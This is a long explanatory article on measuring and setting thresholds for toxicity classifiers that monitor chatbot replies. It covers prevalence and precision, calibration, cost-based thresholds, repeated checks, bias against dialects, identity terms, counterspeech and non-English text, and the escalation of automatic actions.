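Researchers put a lot of toxic text in their test sets so that they have enough to measure recall, but this makes precision look much better than it will be in live use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example from outside toxicity. One detector averaged 95.5% precision on two pools of data in which nearly everything was a true case. On a third pool, where 10.5% were true cases, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula above.

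*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on seven safety benchmarks with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones, so about 93% of its flags were correct. At the same error rates, only 1.3% of its flags would be correct in the example service, where toxic replies are rare.

Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed harmful items. Among the small open models in Hu's test, Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of harmful items.

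Test sets can also make a classifier look worse than it is, because researchers fill them with harmless text that resembles harmful text. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions but only 0.3% of ordinary prompts. On the example service, the first rate would mean 1.4 million mistaken flags a day and the second about 30,000. An operator can't tell from a benchmark which rate is closer to the one it would see on its own traffic.

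Difficult prompts are also a poor guide to whether a new model will behave better than the last one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. One used prompts that had previously caused failures. The other took a random sample of real conversations and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

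The operator therefore needs to measure the false positive rate on its own ordinary replies, and measuring a low rate takes many replies. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that a sample of 100,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that happens 0.003% of the time. The operator can run the classifier on stored replies and have people label only a random sample of the flags. If the high threshold produces 10,995 flags in a day and 227 of 500 randomly chosen flags are wrong, about 5,000 of the day's flags are mistaken. Since nearly all the replies are harmless, the false positive rate is about 5,000 in 10 million, or 0.05%. This method can't measure recall, because the sample includes none of the toxic replies the classifier missed.

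### How much toxicity real traffic contains

The operator needs a realistic estimate of prevalence because precision depends heavily on it. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots between April 2023 and October 2025. They scored messages with two classifiers, Detoxify (only in the languages it supports) and OpenAI's moderation model. The table shows the share of scored chatbot replies that each classifier flagged.

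| Chatbot | Detoxify | OpenAI's moderation model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Grok | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| All five | 1.6% | 3.2% |

The figures for Claude come from only 946 conversations and are the least certain. OpenAI's model flagged 5.18% of replies in WildChat and 4.12% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two older collections. ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts from 2023, is still a common test for guard models, but it doesn't give a toxicity rate for replies because its labels are for what users wrote.

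These are flag rates, and the true rate of toxicity is probably lower. Yan and colleagues counted any message that Detoxify scored above 0.1, a low threshold. OpenAI's model also flags sexual content, violence and self-harm. People may also share a conversation because the chatbot wrote something outrageous, or avoid sharing it for the same reason.

Correcting for false positives can greatly reduce a flag rate. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched about 1.5 million user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M for abuse of the chatbot. They used a list of hostile phrases and OpenAI's harassment and hate flags, which together marked 3.0% of messages. They then had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages. Among those flagged only by OpenAI's model, it judged just 8% to be aimed at the chatbot, and most of the rest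 were requests for toxic content. After correcting for precision, the team estimated that 0.90% of messages were abusive toward the chatbot. The estimate could be too low, since the team found four missed cases among 29 messages that neither method had flagged. They also warn against treating it as a rate for chatbots in general, because the users had come to a site for testing and comparing models.

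The share of toxic conversations varies widely between services. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that 1.54 million toxic conversations were removed from WildChat-4.8M and 3.20 million were kept, so about a third had counted as toxic. In the data that Zeng and colleagues used, the share of conversations with a user message flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.5% to 7.2% depending on the chatbot. Most of that difference appeared in users' first messages, before the chatbot had replied, so it came mainly from who used each chatbot and what they wanted from it.

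OpenAI tracks abuse and hate in ChatGPT's replies. Sheahan and Carroll report that the rates of the failures it tracks span four orders of magnitude, but they don't give a rate for each category. An operator can use the simulation method on its own stored conversations to estimate how often a new model will write toxic replies. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. The example service's rate of one in 1,000 is far above that limit.

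An operator can also try to work back from the share of replies its monitor flags. If that share is $q$, the standard correction is:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

At the low threshold, the example service flags 1.089% of its replies, and the formula correctly returns a prevalence of 0.1% if the operator knows that the false positive rate is 1%. If the operator believes the rate is 0.9%, the estimate rises to 0.21%, and if the operator believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied automated checks on customer-service-style agents, describes a worse case, in which the check found no problems and no formula could recover the true rate. An operator therefore needs people to label replies when toxicity is rare.

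The example's 0.1% is thus only one plausible figure. The same two thresholds would perform very differently at others.

| Prevalence | Precision at the low threshold | Precision at the high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.6% | 92.4% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 54.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 10.7% |

### What a score means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the share of texts that really are toxic. Among replies that score 0.8, for instance, 80% should be toxic. To test this, the operator groups replies by score, has people label some from each group, and compares the average score with the share they call toxic. An invented result might look like this:

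| Average score | Replies labelled | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 110 | 55% |

This classifier ranks replies sensibly, but its scores are much too high. The operator should label similar numbers of replies from each score range, because a random sample of all replies would contain hardly any with high scores.

Researchers often summarise such a test as the expected calibration error. They sort the classifier's decisions into bands by confidence, which is the score itself for a decision of "toxic" and one minus the score for "safe". The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

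$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|a_m - c_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of decisions in band $m$, $N$ is the total number of decisions, $a_m$ is the share of decisions in the band that were right, and $c_m$ is their average confidence. If half of the decisions are in bands where $a_m$ and $c_m$ differ by 0.1, and the other half are in bands where they differ by 0.3, the error is 0.2, or 20%.

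Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Even the best had average calibration errors of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies, and the models tended to be overconfident. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. The original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. An operator should therefore test a guard model on replies from its own chatbot.

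A low calibration error doesn't mean a classifier is useful. If a classifier gave every reply in the example service a score of 0.001, its calibration would be nearly perfect, but it would never find a toxic reply. In Hu's test, OLMo 2 had one of the lowest errors even though it missed over half of the harmful items. Calibration near the threshold matters most to the operator.

One common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides the logit $z$ (the raw number behind the score) by a constant $T$ before converting it to a score:

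$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

With $T = 4$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76. Hu fitted one temperature to each of six models, using half of the test items, and checked the result on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size. But temperature scaling keeps replies in the same order by score, so it can't help a classifier tell toxic replies from harmless ones.

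It also can't correct for a change in prevalence, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. If a classifier is calibrated on data with prevalence $\pi_0$ and the live service has prevalence $\pi_1$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability $p_1$ from the old one $p_0$:

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Adjusting a score from an even split to the example service's rate of toxic replies divides its odds by 999. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so it becomes a probability of 0.9%. A score of 0.99 becomes 9%, and a score must reach 0.999 to become 50%. Perspective's scores, which Hartmann and colleagues criticised for assuming an even split, would need at least this correction.

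This correction assumes that only the proportion of toxic replies has changed, and that toxic and harmless replies each still resemble their counterparts in the original data. That won't be true if the original data contained deliberately difficult harmless text. With enough labels from live traffic, the operator can avoid the assumption by fitting the relationship between scores and toxicity directly.

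Even small changes to the set-up can make a chosen threshold unsuitable. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions to four models and tested each model on three benchmarks. In four of the 12 cases, the model's errors changed from mostly false alarms to mostly misses, or the reverse. Operators should test the threshold again after editing a guard model's instructions.

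### Choosing a threshold from costs

Calibrated scores let the operator work out a threshold from how much each mistake matters. Suppose a miss is $\lambda$ times as bad as a false alarm. If a reply has probability $p$ of being toxic, flagging it has an expected cost of $1-p$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $\lambda p$. Flagging is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

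Suppose the example service responds to a flag by discarding the reply and having the chatbot write another. A false alarm makes the user wait briefly. If the operator considers one toxic reply as bad as 20 needless rewrites, it should rewrite any reply with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being toxic.

If the scores aren't calibrated, the operator can compare total costs instead, counting each needless rewrite as 1 and each miss as 20.

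| | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Low threshold | 20,000 | 99,900 | 119,900 |
| High threshold | 80,000 | 4,995 | 84,995 |

The high threshold is better than the low one. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 97,905 flags, but only 3,000 of them (3.1%) are correct, which is below the 4.8% needed to justify a rewrite. The share of correct flags at the low threshold is 8.3% overall because it includes the flags also raised at the high threshold, which are more often correct.

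Nobody can say exactly how many needless rewrites are as bad as one insult, but a rough estimate is often enough. The high threshold is the best of these three options for any value of $\lambda$ from 1 to 31. At 32 or above, the low threshold is better.

Hu uses the same reasoning to choose between models. The cost per item is

$$C = (1-\pi)F + \pi\lambda M$$

where $M$ is the share of harmful items the model misses. When misses and false alarms mattered equally, OLMo 2 was the cheapest of the open models if at most 5% of the content was harmful, because it raised few false alarms. But the formula should also include the option of flagging nothing. At the example service's prevalence, each of Hu's six open general-purpose models would cost more than flagging nothing unless a miss were over 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Their false alarm rates on ordinary replies would probably be lower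 than on these benchmarks, so the real figure might be less extreme.

Weights can apply to individual mistakes or to error rates, and the two are easy to confuse. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a single percentage point of false positives would involve 999 times as many prompts as a single percentage point of misses. One missed attack would then count as much as about 100 false alarms, even though the miss rate has the smaller weight.

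### Whether to favour recall or precision

People who favour recall can argue that a missed toxic reply does more harm than a mistaken flag. A user can't unread a threat, and may be a child or someone in distress, while a needless rewrite takes a second or two. The high threshold lets 4,000 toxic replies a day through unflagged, so the operator doesn't see them. A second classifier or a reviewer can discard a mistaken flag but can't catch a reply that was never flagged. Google's experience also supports favouring recall. With the weights Kramár and colleagues first chose, their preferred probe design wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts but missed 17% of short attacks. They considered the miss rates too high and gave misses five times as much weight, after which the same design wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 9%.

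The argument for precision is that false flags affect far more people. Lowering the threshold in the example service catches 3,000 more toxic replies and disrupts almost 95,000 more harmless ones, or 32 for each extra catch. Many of those users are doing something the policy explicitly allows, such as translating an abusive message or writing a villain's dialogue. Hu warns that flagging too much silences users and overwhelms the people who review flags. If 11 of every 12 flags are wrong, reviewers may start dismissing them without reading carefully, and the service would then act on fewer than the 90% of toxic replies that the monitor flags. Labellers will also disagree about whether some of the extra catches are toxic, while a user whose novel keeps stopping mid-scene clearly has reason to complain.

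The two sides mostly disagree about how much harm a false flag does. If a flag only sends the reply to another classifier and the user never notices, favouring recall has little downside. If a flag interrupts a user or goes on their record, the case for precision is stronger at a prevalence of 0.1%, unless the operator thinks a miss is dozens of times as bad as a false flag.

### Separate thresholds for actions and categories

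A single threshold can't suit every action, because a false alarm does more harm when the action is more severe. The ratios below are invented, but the probabilities are calculated from them with the formula.

| Action | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reply to a second classifier | 200 times | 0.5% |
| Rewrite a reply | 20 times | 4.8% |
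| Ask a person to read a reply | 5 times | 17% |
| Restrict an account over a user's message | one-twentieth | 95% |

Categories need separate thresholds partly because some are much rarer than others. Suppose only 500 of the example service's 10,000 toxic replies are threats. A threat classifier with the high threshold's error rates would find 300 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 other replies, so its precision would be under 6%. The operator might accept that precision for threats but not for mild insults. Scores may also not be comparable across categories, since 0.7 can correspond to different probabilities for threats and insults.

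False flags also add up across categories. If four categories each have a false positive rate of 0.05% and wrongly flag different replies, the combined rate is 0.2%, or about 20,000 harmless replies a day. An operator should set a limit on the combined rate and divide it among the categories, giving a larger share to the most harmful ones.

### How repeated checks add up

So far, each false positive rate has been for a whole reply. A monitor that checks a reply several times has several chances to make a mistake. If the checks are independent and each has a false positive rate $f$, the chance of at least one false flag in $n$ checks is

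$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check, 16 checks per reply would flag 1.6% of harmless replies, or about 159,000 a day in the example service. Precision would then be below 6% even if the monitor caught every toxic reply. Harmless conversations with 20 such replies would each have 320 checks, and 27% of them would get at least one false flag. To keep the false-positive rate for a whole reply at 0.05%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.003% per check.

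Checks on the same reply are rarely independent. A classifier that rereads the whole reply after each sentence sees much of the same text every time, so text that causes one false alarm may cause another. If every check on a reply gave the same result, 16 checks would flag the same 0.1% of harmless replies as one check. Most monitors will flag between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmless replies.

For example, suppose 1% of conversations are role-play with a villain, and each check on a harmless reply in them has a 10% chance of a false flag. No other harmless conversation gets one. The average rate per check is still 0.1%, but all the false flags are now in the role-play conversations.

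| | Independent checks | Mistakes only in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies flagged after 16 checks | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Harmless conversations flagged after 320 checks | 27% | 1% |
| Harmless replies with two flags in a row | 0.0015% | 0.13% |

The last row shows the effect of requiring two consecutive flags before acting, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does with tokens. This removes nearly all false alarms if the checks are independent, but far fewer if the same text repeatedly triggers false flags.

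An operator can avoid guessing about correlation by running the full sequence of checks on stored harmless replies and counting how many get at least one flag, as Yu and colleagues did for SentGuard. The operator should do the same for whole conversations and for individual users. In the role-play example, each conversation with a villain would average 32 false flags, while all other conversations would get none.

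## Who is wrongly flagged and what is missed

Mistaken flags can also cluster on certain users, as in the role-play example. A service's average false positive rate can look acceptable even when a minority of users are wrongly flagged far more often than the rest.

Suppose the example service has two groups of users, and the smaller group makes up a tenth of the total. Toxic replies are equally common in both groups, and the monitor catches 60% of them in each. But the false positive rate is 0.05% for the larger group and 0.5% for the smaller one.

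| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 450,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Harmless replies a day | 8,991,000 | 999,000 | 9,990,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.095% |
| Wrongful flags a day | 4,496 | 4,995 | 9,491 |
| Share of wrongful flags | 47% | 53% | 100% |
| Precision | 54.6% | 10.7% | 38.7% |

A tenth of the users get more than half of the wrongful flags. Each of them is wrongly flagged once every 10 days on average, compared with once every 100 days for each of the other users. The overall rate of 0.095% doesn't show this difference.

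If the smaller group makes up a share $g$ of users and its false positive rate is $r$ times the other group's, its share of wrongful flags is

$$\frac{gr}{gr + 1 - g}$$

A tenfold gap is an extreme case. With a twofold gap, closer to what some studies of dialect have found, the smaller group would get 18% of the wrongful flags.

### Identity terms

In August 2017, Perspective scored "I am a man" at 0.20, "I am a woman" at 0.42 and "I am a gay black woman" at 0.87, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*. Jigsaw traced the problem to its training data. Most of the comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, and people had mostly labelled them correctly. But too few harmless comments used the same words, so the model learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Jigsaw then gave the harmless examples more weight in training. Scores for these sentences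 improved, but the 2020 study still found false positives on everyday text.

Other companies' classifiers have the same weakness. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024. In one test, they took sentences that named a minority group and replaced only that name with the name of a majority group. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of the five, and words for Latino people usually scored no higher than words for white people.

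Google's service did much worse on one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless. It flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The team also found the same imbalance that had skewed Perspective's results. In one widely used dataset, annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing the tested minority terms as hate speech.

For a chatbot, this means that advice on coming out to one's parents could score higher than equally kind advice about changing jobs.

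### Dialects and reclaimed slurs

Bias against dialects can start with the people who label the data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that hate speech datasets linked features of African American English to toxicity. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

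A more recent paper, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), found a similar gap after using a language model to rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts in five English dialects. A filter based on DistilBERT wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Random typos had almost no effect, so the filter was reacting to something more specific than unfamiliar spelling.

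OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught 26.9% of the toxic prompts in African American English, compared with 30.0% in standard English. The dialect text was machine-written, so results for real speakers might differ.

Classifiers may also mistake a dialect for anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best emotion classifiers it tested wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American English, and joy less often.

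Chatbots usually answer in standard English, so classifier errors on dialect mostly affect the scores for users' messages. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, can appear in both users' messages and chatbots' replies, such as when a user asks for help with a speech that contains one.

Sabadin and colleagues describe an older test in which four classifiers correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless texts with reclaimed slurs. The same classifiers correctly passed almost all texts with harmless swearing. The difference probably comes from the training data, which contains plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

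Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, repeated this kind of test with newer models and 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. WildGuard flagged all of these, possibly in part because it was built to judge conversations with chatbots and received the posts as if they were requests. The other systems did better, but none agreed reliably with the community's labels. Agreement was worst for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system did no better than chance.

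Adding an exception for reclaimed slurs to a model's policy may not make the model better at recognising them. When Chance and Chang added one to the policy for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, its F1 for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its scores fell for hateful posts as well as reclaimed ones, making it more likely to miss real abuse.

### Quoted abuse and counterspeech

A classifier that reacts to abusive words will also flag people who repeat those words to object to them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of hateful statements and experts' responses to them. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the responses, and GPT-4 wrongly classified 8.9% of them as hateful.

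Gligorić and colleagues blame the way researchers build datasets. Researchers often collect text by searching for words common in abuse, then ask annotators whether it "contains" hateful language. A response that quotes an insult does contain hateful language, so annotators may label it the same way as the insult.

Quotation marks didn't help GPT-4, which misjudged 29% of the responses that had them and 7% of those that didn't, although the first figure appears to rest on only seven texts. In a larger set of responses, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of those defending Jewish people and about 1% of those defending women.

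Some guard models newer than GPT-4 do worse on harder tests. Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, from 2025, flagged about 65% of counterspeech. Their texts were short and deliberately similar to hate speech, so the rate in ordinary conversation would be lower.

### Fiction and role-play

There is less evidence on fiction. Hartmann and colleagues' audit of commercial services cites a study in which a GPT model wrote 3,309 synopses of popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial portion of them, and it flagged some genres more than others. The study tested plot summaries, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would interrupt a user's role-play.

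The likely cause is again the training data. Perspective, for example, learned from comments on sites such as Wikipedia and The New York Times, where threats are rarely part of a fictional story. Some people also disguise harmful requests as stories, so a guard model that flags fiction more readily will catch more of these requests but wrongly flag more novelists. In tests of its guard model, *GLiGuard* (2026) found that most genuine false positives came from alarming words in harmless contexts, while the misses were mainly harmful requests inside elaborate fictional narratives.

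Humour also causes false flags. In tests on YouTube comments, *Moderating Harm* (2025) found that a Claude model tended to flag sarcasm, exaggeration and "informal roasts" that human reviewers considered harmless. The example service's policy allows light teasing on request, so its operator would need to test the classifier on such jokes.

Guard models are getting better at handling innocent requests that sound dangerous, but they still wrongly flag some of them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guard model wrongly flagged 9.05% of harmless prompts containing language usually associated with harm and missed 3.3% of the harmful prompts in the same test.

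### Languages other than English

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) found that Perspective scored German as more toxic than other languages. In the main sample of about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, the median score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To check whether Germans were just ruder, the team translated German tweets about vaccines into English and scored them again, and the median fell from 0.132 to 0.012. On average, moderation based on these scores would have affected about four times as many tweets and users in German as in the English translations.

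Letters such as "ä" and "ü" did not cause the problem, and the team couldn't find the cause without access to the model. In other languages, Perspective missed obvious abuse. According to Hartmann and colleagues' review, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

Uneven training data can lead a classifier to flag harmless messages and miss abusive ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises a guard model's score for harm. A model could learn this shortcut if, for instance, most of its training examples in Arabic script were harmful. A model trained on too few examples of abuse in a language may miss insults that are obvious to a native speaker.

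Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages to see whether newer guard models have closed these gaps. They used harmless texts that resembled hate speech and hateful texts that contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table gives some results for the two larger guard models, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and the multilingual PolyGuard.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless texts flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful texts missed | PolyGuard: harmless texts flagged | PolyGuard: hateful texts missed |
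|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The old pattern has partly changed. Both models flag too many harmless texts in every language, but the differences between languages are no larger than chance would produce. The large differences are now in what the models miss. Both models often fail to recognise hate in Hindi, even though their false positives alone would suggest that they treat Hindi speakers best.

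These were deliberately hard cases, and the guard models were designed to judge requests to a chatbot rather than hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells detection systems, though they didn't test its products.

Uneven errors can also mislead an operator about its own chatbot. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), harmless extra training in several languages increased the share of a chatbot's answers that a guard model flagged. The rise was largest in Korean, a language the extra training didn't include. People who read the answers without knowing which version wrote them also found a rise, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the one measured with the guard model.

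### What classifiers miss

Abuse without abusive words is hard to detect in English too. ToxiGen, a partly machine-written test set, includes a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without mentioning race. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, the commercial services missed from 33% (OpenAI) to 75% (Perspective) of the hateful texts in this set. They missed 2% to 28% in a set of longer comments with more explicit abuse. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped lower the scores of hateful texts.

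Classifiers miss toxic messages for largely the same reason they wrongly flag harmless ones. A classifier that relies on identity terms and slurs will flag a harmless sentence that contains them and miss a cruel one that doesn't. In Hu's benchmark, two models flagged someone's harmless description of themselves, and another missed a statement that excluded a group without using a slur.

Abuse can also build up over many turns. A chatbot might tell a user that they have misunderstood again, later that their friends must be tired of explaining things, and eventually that nobody else would put up with them. If each reply scores 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, the monitor flags none of them. An operator could look for this by scoring the last ten replies together as well as each new one.

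Nobody knows how often monitors miss abuse that builds up over a conversation. The closest figure comes from Google's cyber misuse probe, which missed 26% of conversations that became harmful gradually. Sabadin and colleagues point out that people who groom children online rely heavily on praise, small talk and requests for secrecy, and almost none of those messages would look harmful alone. They found no public test set that pairs grooming conversations with harmless ones that use the same words.

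Classifiers can also miss abuse in long replies, as with Perspective's 501-character limit. Hartmann and colleagues note in their audit that OpenAI's service works best on pieces of about 2,000 characters, so the operator would have to split a 10,000-character story into five. A piece that begins mid-scene might not show that a villain is speaking, so the software should send the user's request and some of the preceding text with it.

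People can also disguise abuse to avoid detection, so a monitor's recall on disguised abuse may be lower than its recall on ordinary test sets.

### More varied training data

Adding training examples from the affected groups addresses the cause of many of these errors. When Kim and colleagues trained DistilBERT on standard English alone, its false positive rates for the five dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the gap fell below 0.2 points.

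That result is probably too optimistic. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and the retrained classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, which suggests the test was easy. Real speech also varies more than dialect text written by one language model. But the experiment shows that a small amount of missing data can cause a large gap.

The main difficulty is finding native speakers to write and label examples, since the finished classifier can be small. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes a 270-million-parameter classifier, trained on English and African-language data, that was competitive with the nine-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma across ten African languages.

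The operator should also check that reducing false flags hasn't lowered recall. Sabadin and colleagues recommend treating a fix for one kind of error as unfinished until someone has measured its effect on the other.

### Separate thresholds

A separate threshold for each language can help when a classifier ranks replies well but scores one language higher than another. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, one toxicity classifier gave harmless texts a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, Portuguese speakers would get many more wrongful flags.

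But a new threshold can't improve how a classifier ranks texts. Researchers measure ranking with the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Hindi, both larger guard models scored 0.54, while individual native speakers reached 0.92 on a comparable measure. At 0.54, moving the threshold mostly exchanges wrongly flagged texts for missed ones, or the reverse.

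Suppose the operator of the example service raises the smaller group's threshold until its false positive rate drops to 0.05% and its recall falls from 60% to 30%. Wrongful flags would drop from 4,995 a day to about 500. But the monitor would miss 700 of that group's 1,000 toxic replies instead of 400, so the group's members would see more abuse.

A shared threshold can be unfair when the same score means different things for different groups. If a score of 0.8 means a 50% chance of toxicity in English and a 10% chance in Portuguese, a shared threshold interrupts Portuguese speakers on much weaker evidence. Setting each group's threshold at the same probability of toxicity applies one standard to everyone. Some people will still object that group thresholds are unfair in principle, because two users could receive equally harmless replies with the same score and only one would get a flag.

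Setting a separate threshold for each group works well for languages, which software can usually identify from the text. It works less well for race, religion or sexual orientation, because the operator would have to guess these traits for each user and keep a record of the guesses, which are sensitive and in some cases wrong. Dialect is an awkward case because software can detect it from the text, but it often reveals a user's ethnicity. For these groups, better training data is a safer remedy than a separate threshold.

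Setting a separate threshold for each language requires people who can label flagged replies in that language. It also requires enough examples, because small samples can make error rates appear to differ between languages when they don't. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier had the same 10% error rate in ten languages and the operator tested 100 texts in each, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about nine percentage points on average.

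### Context and second checks

Showing the classifier more of the conversation should help most with quotation, role-play and gradual abuse. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues recommend that its successors take account of who is speaking, who is the target and what came before. There is less direct evidence on how much this added context reduces a classifier's errors.

Using context also has drawbacks. In a conversation of 20 equally long exchanges, a classifier that rereads the whole conversation so far at each turn processes about ten times as much text as one that reads only the latest exchange. It also needs access to more of the user's private conversation, and details about the speaker's identity would be especially sensitive.

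A second check by a larger model is better supported by evidence, at least for counterspeech. Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language isn't the same as using it, gave it examples, and asked it to reason before answering. Its false positive rate on counterspeech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while its recall on real hate speech fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%.

If a second check reduced both kinds of flag in the two-group example by the same proportions, wrongful flags would fall from about 9,500 to 1,650 a day and correct ones from 6,000 to about 5,820. Checking all the flagged replies at GPT-4's earlier price would cost about $22 a day, or several times that if the model wrote out its reasoning. But the smaller group would still get 53% of the wrongful flags unless the second model was especially good at correcting mistakes about that group.

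The operator also has to choose the second model carefully. When Majumdar and colleagues changed the type of example in the instructions, the share of random Bluesky posts that Gemma 3 flagged rose from 28% to 55%. People flagged 2.4% of the same posts, and Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% whichever examples it received. Larger models don't help every language equally. In nine of the languages that Sabadin and colleagues tested, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the eight-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

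## Linking scores to automatic actions

Some flags will be wrong even after a second check, so the operator has to decide how much its software may do in response to a flag before a person reviews it. At the high threshold, the example service's monitor produces about 11,000 flags a day, far too many for a person to read each one while the user waits.

### From a log entry to a paused account

The percentages in the table come from the earlier formula for choosing a threshold. The percentage for warning a user applies if failing to warn is half as bad as warning by mistake, and the one for ending a chat applies if failing to end it is one-fifth as bad as ending it by mistake. These ratios are invented, and another operator might choose different ones.

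| Action | Evidence to require | What a mistake costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | A 0.5% chance that the text is toxic | Nothing visible, though a record remains |
| Answer more cautiously | Several raised scores in one conversation | Blander or less complete answers |
| Switch to another model | A toxic reply, or replies that grow steadily more hostile | A change of tone, perhaps a slower answer |
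| Stop or rewrite the reply | A 4.8% chance that the reply is toxic | A short wait, or a lost passage |
| Warn the user | A 67% chance that the user broke the policy | An unfair accusation |
| End the chat | An 83% chance, and abuse that continued after a warning | The loss of a conversation |
| Pause the account | A 95% chance, based on several conversations | The loss of everything the account gives access to |

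A flag at the high threshold is right 54.6% of the time on average. That is accurate enough to trigger a rewrite but not to warn the user, who may not have caused the toxicity even when the flag is right.

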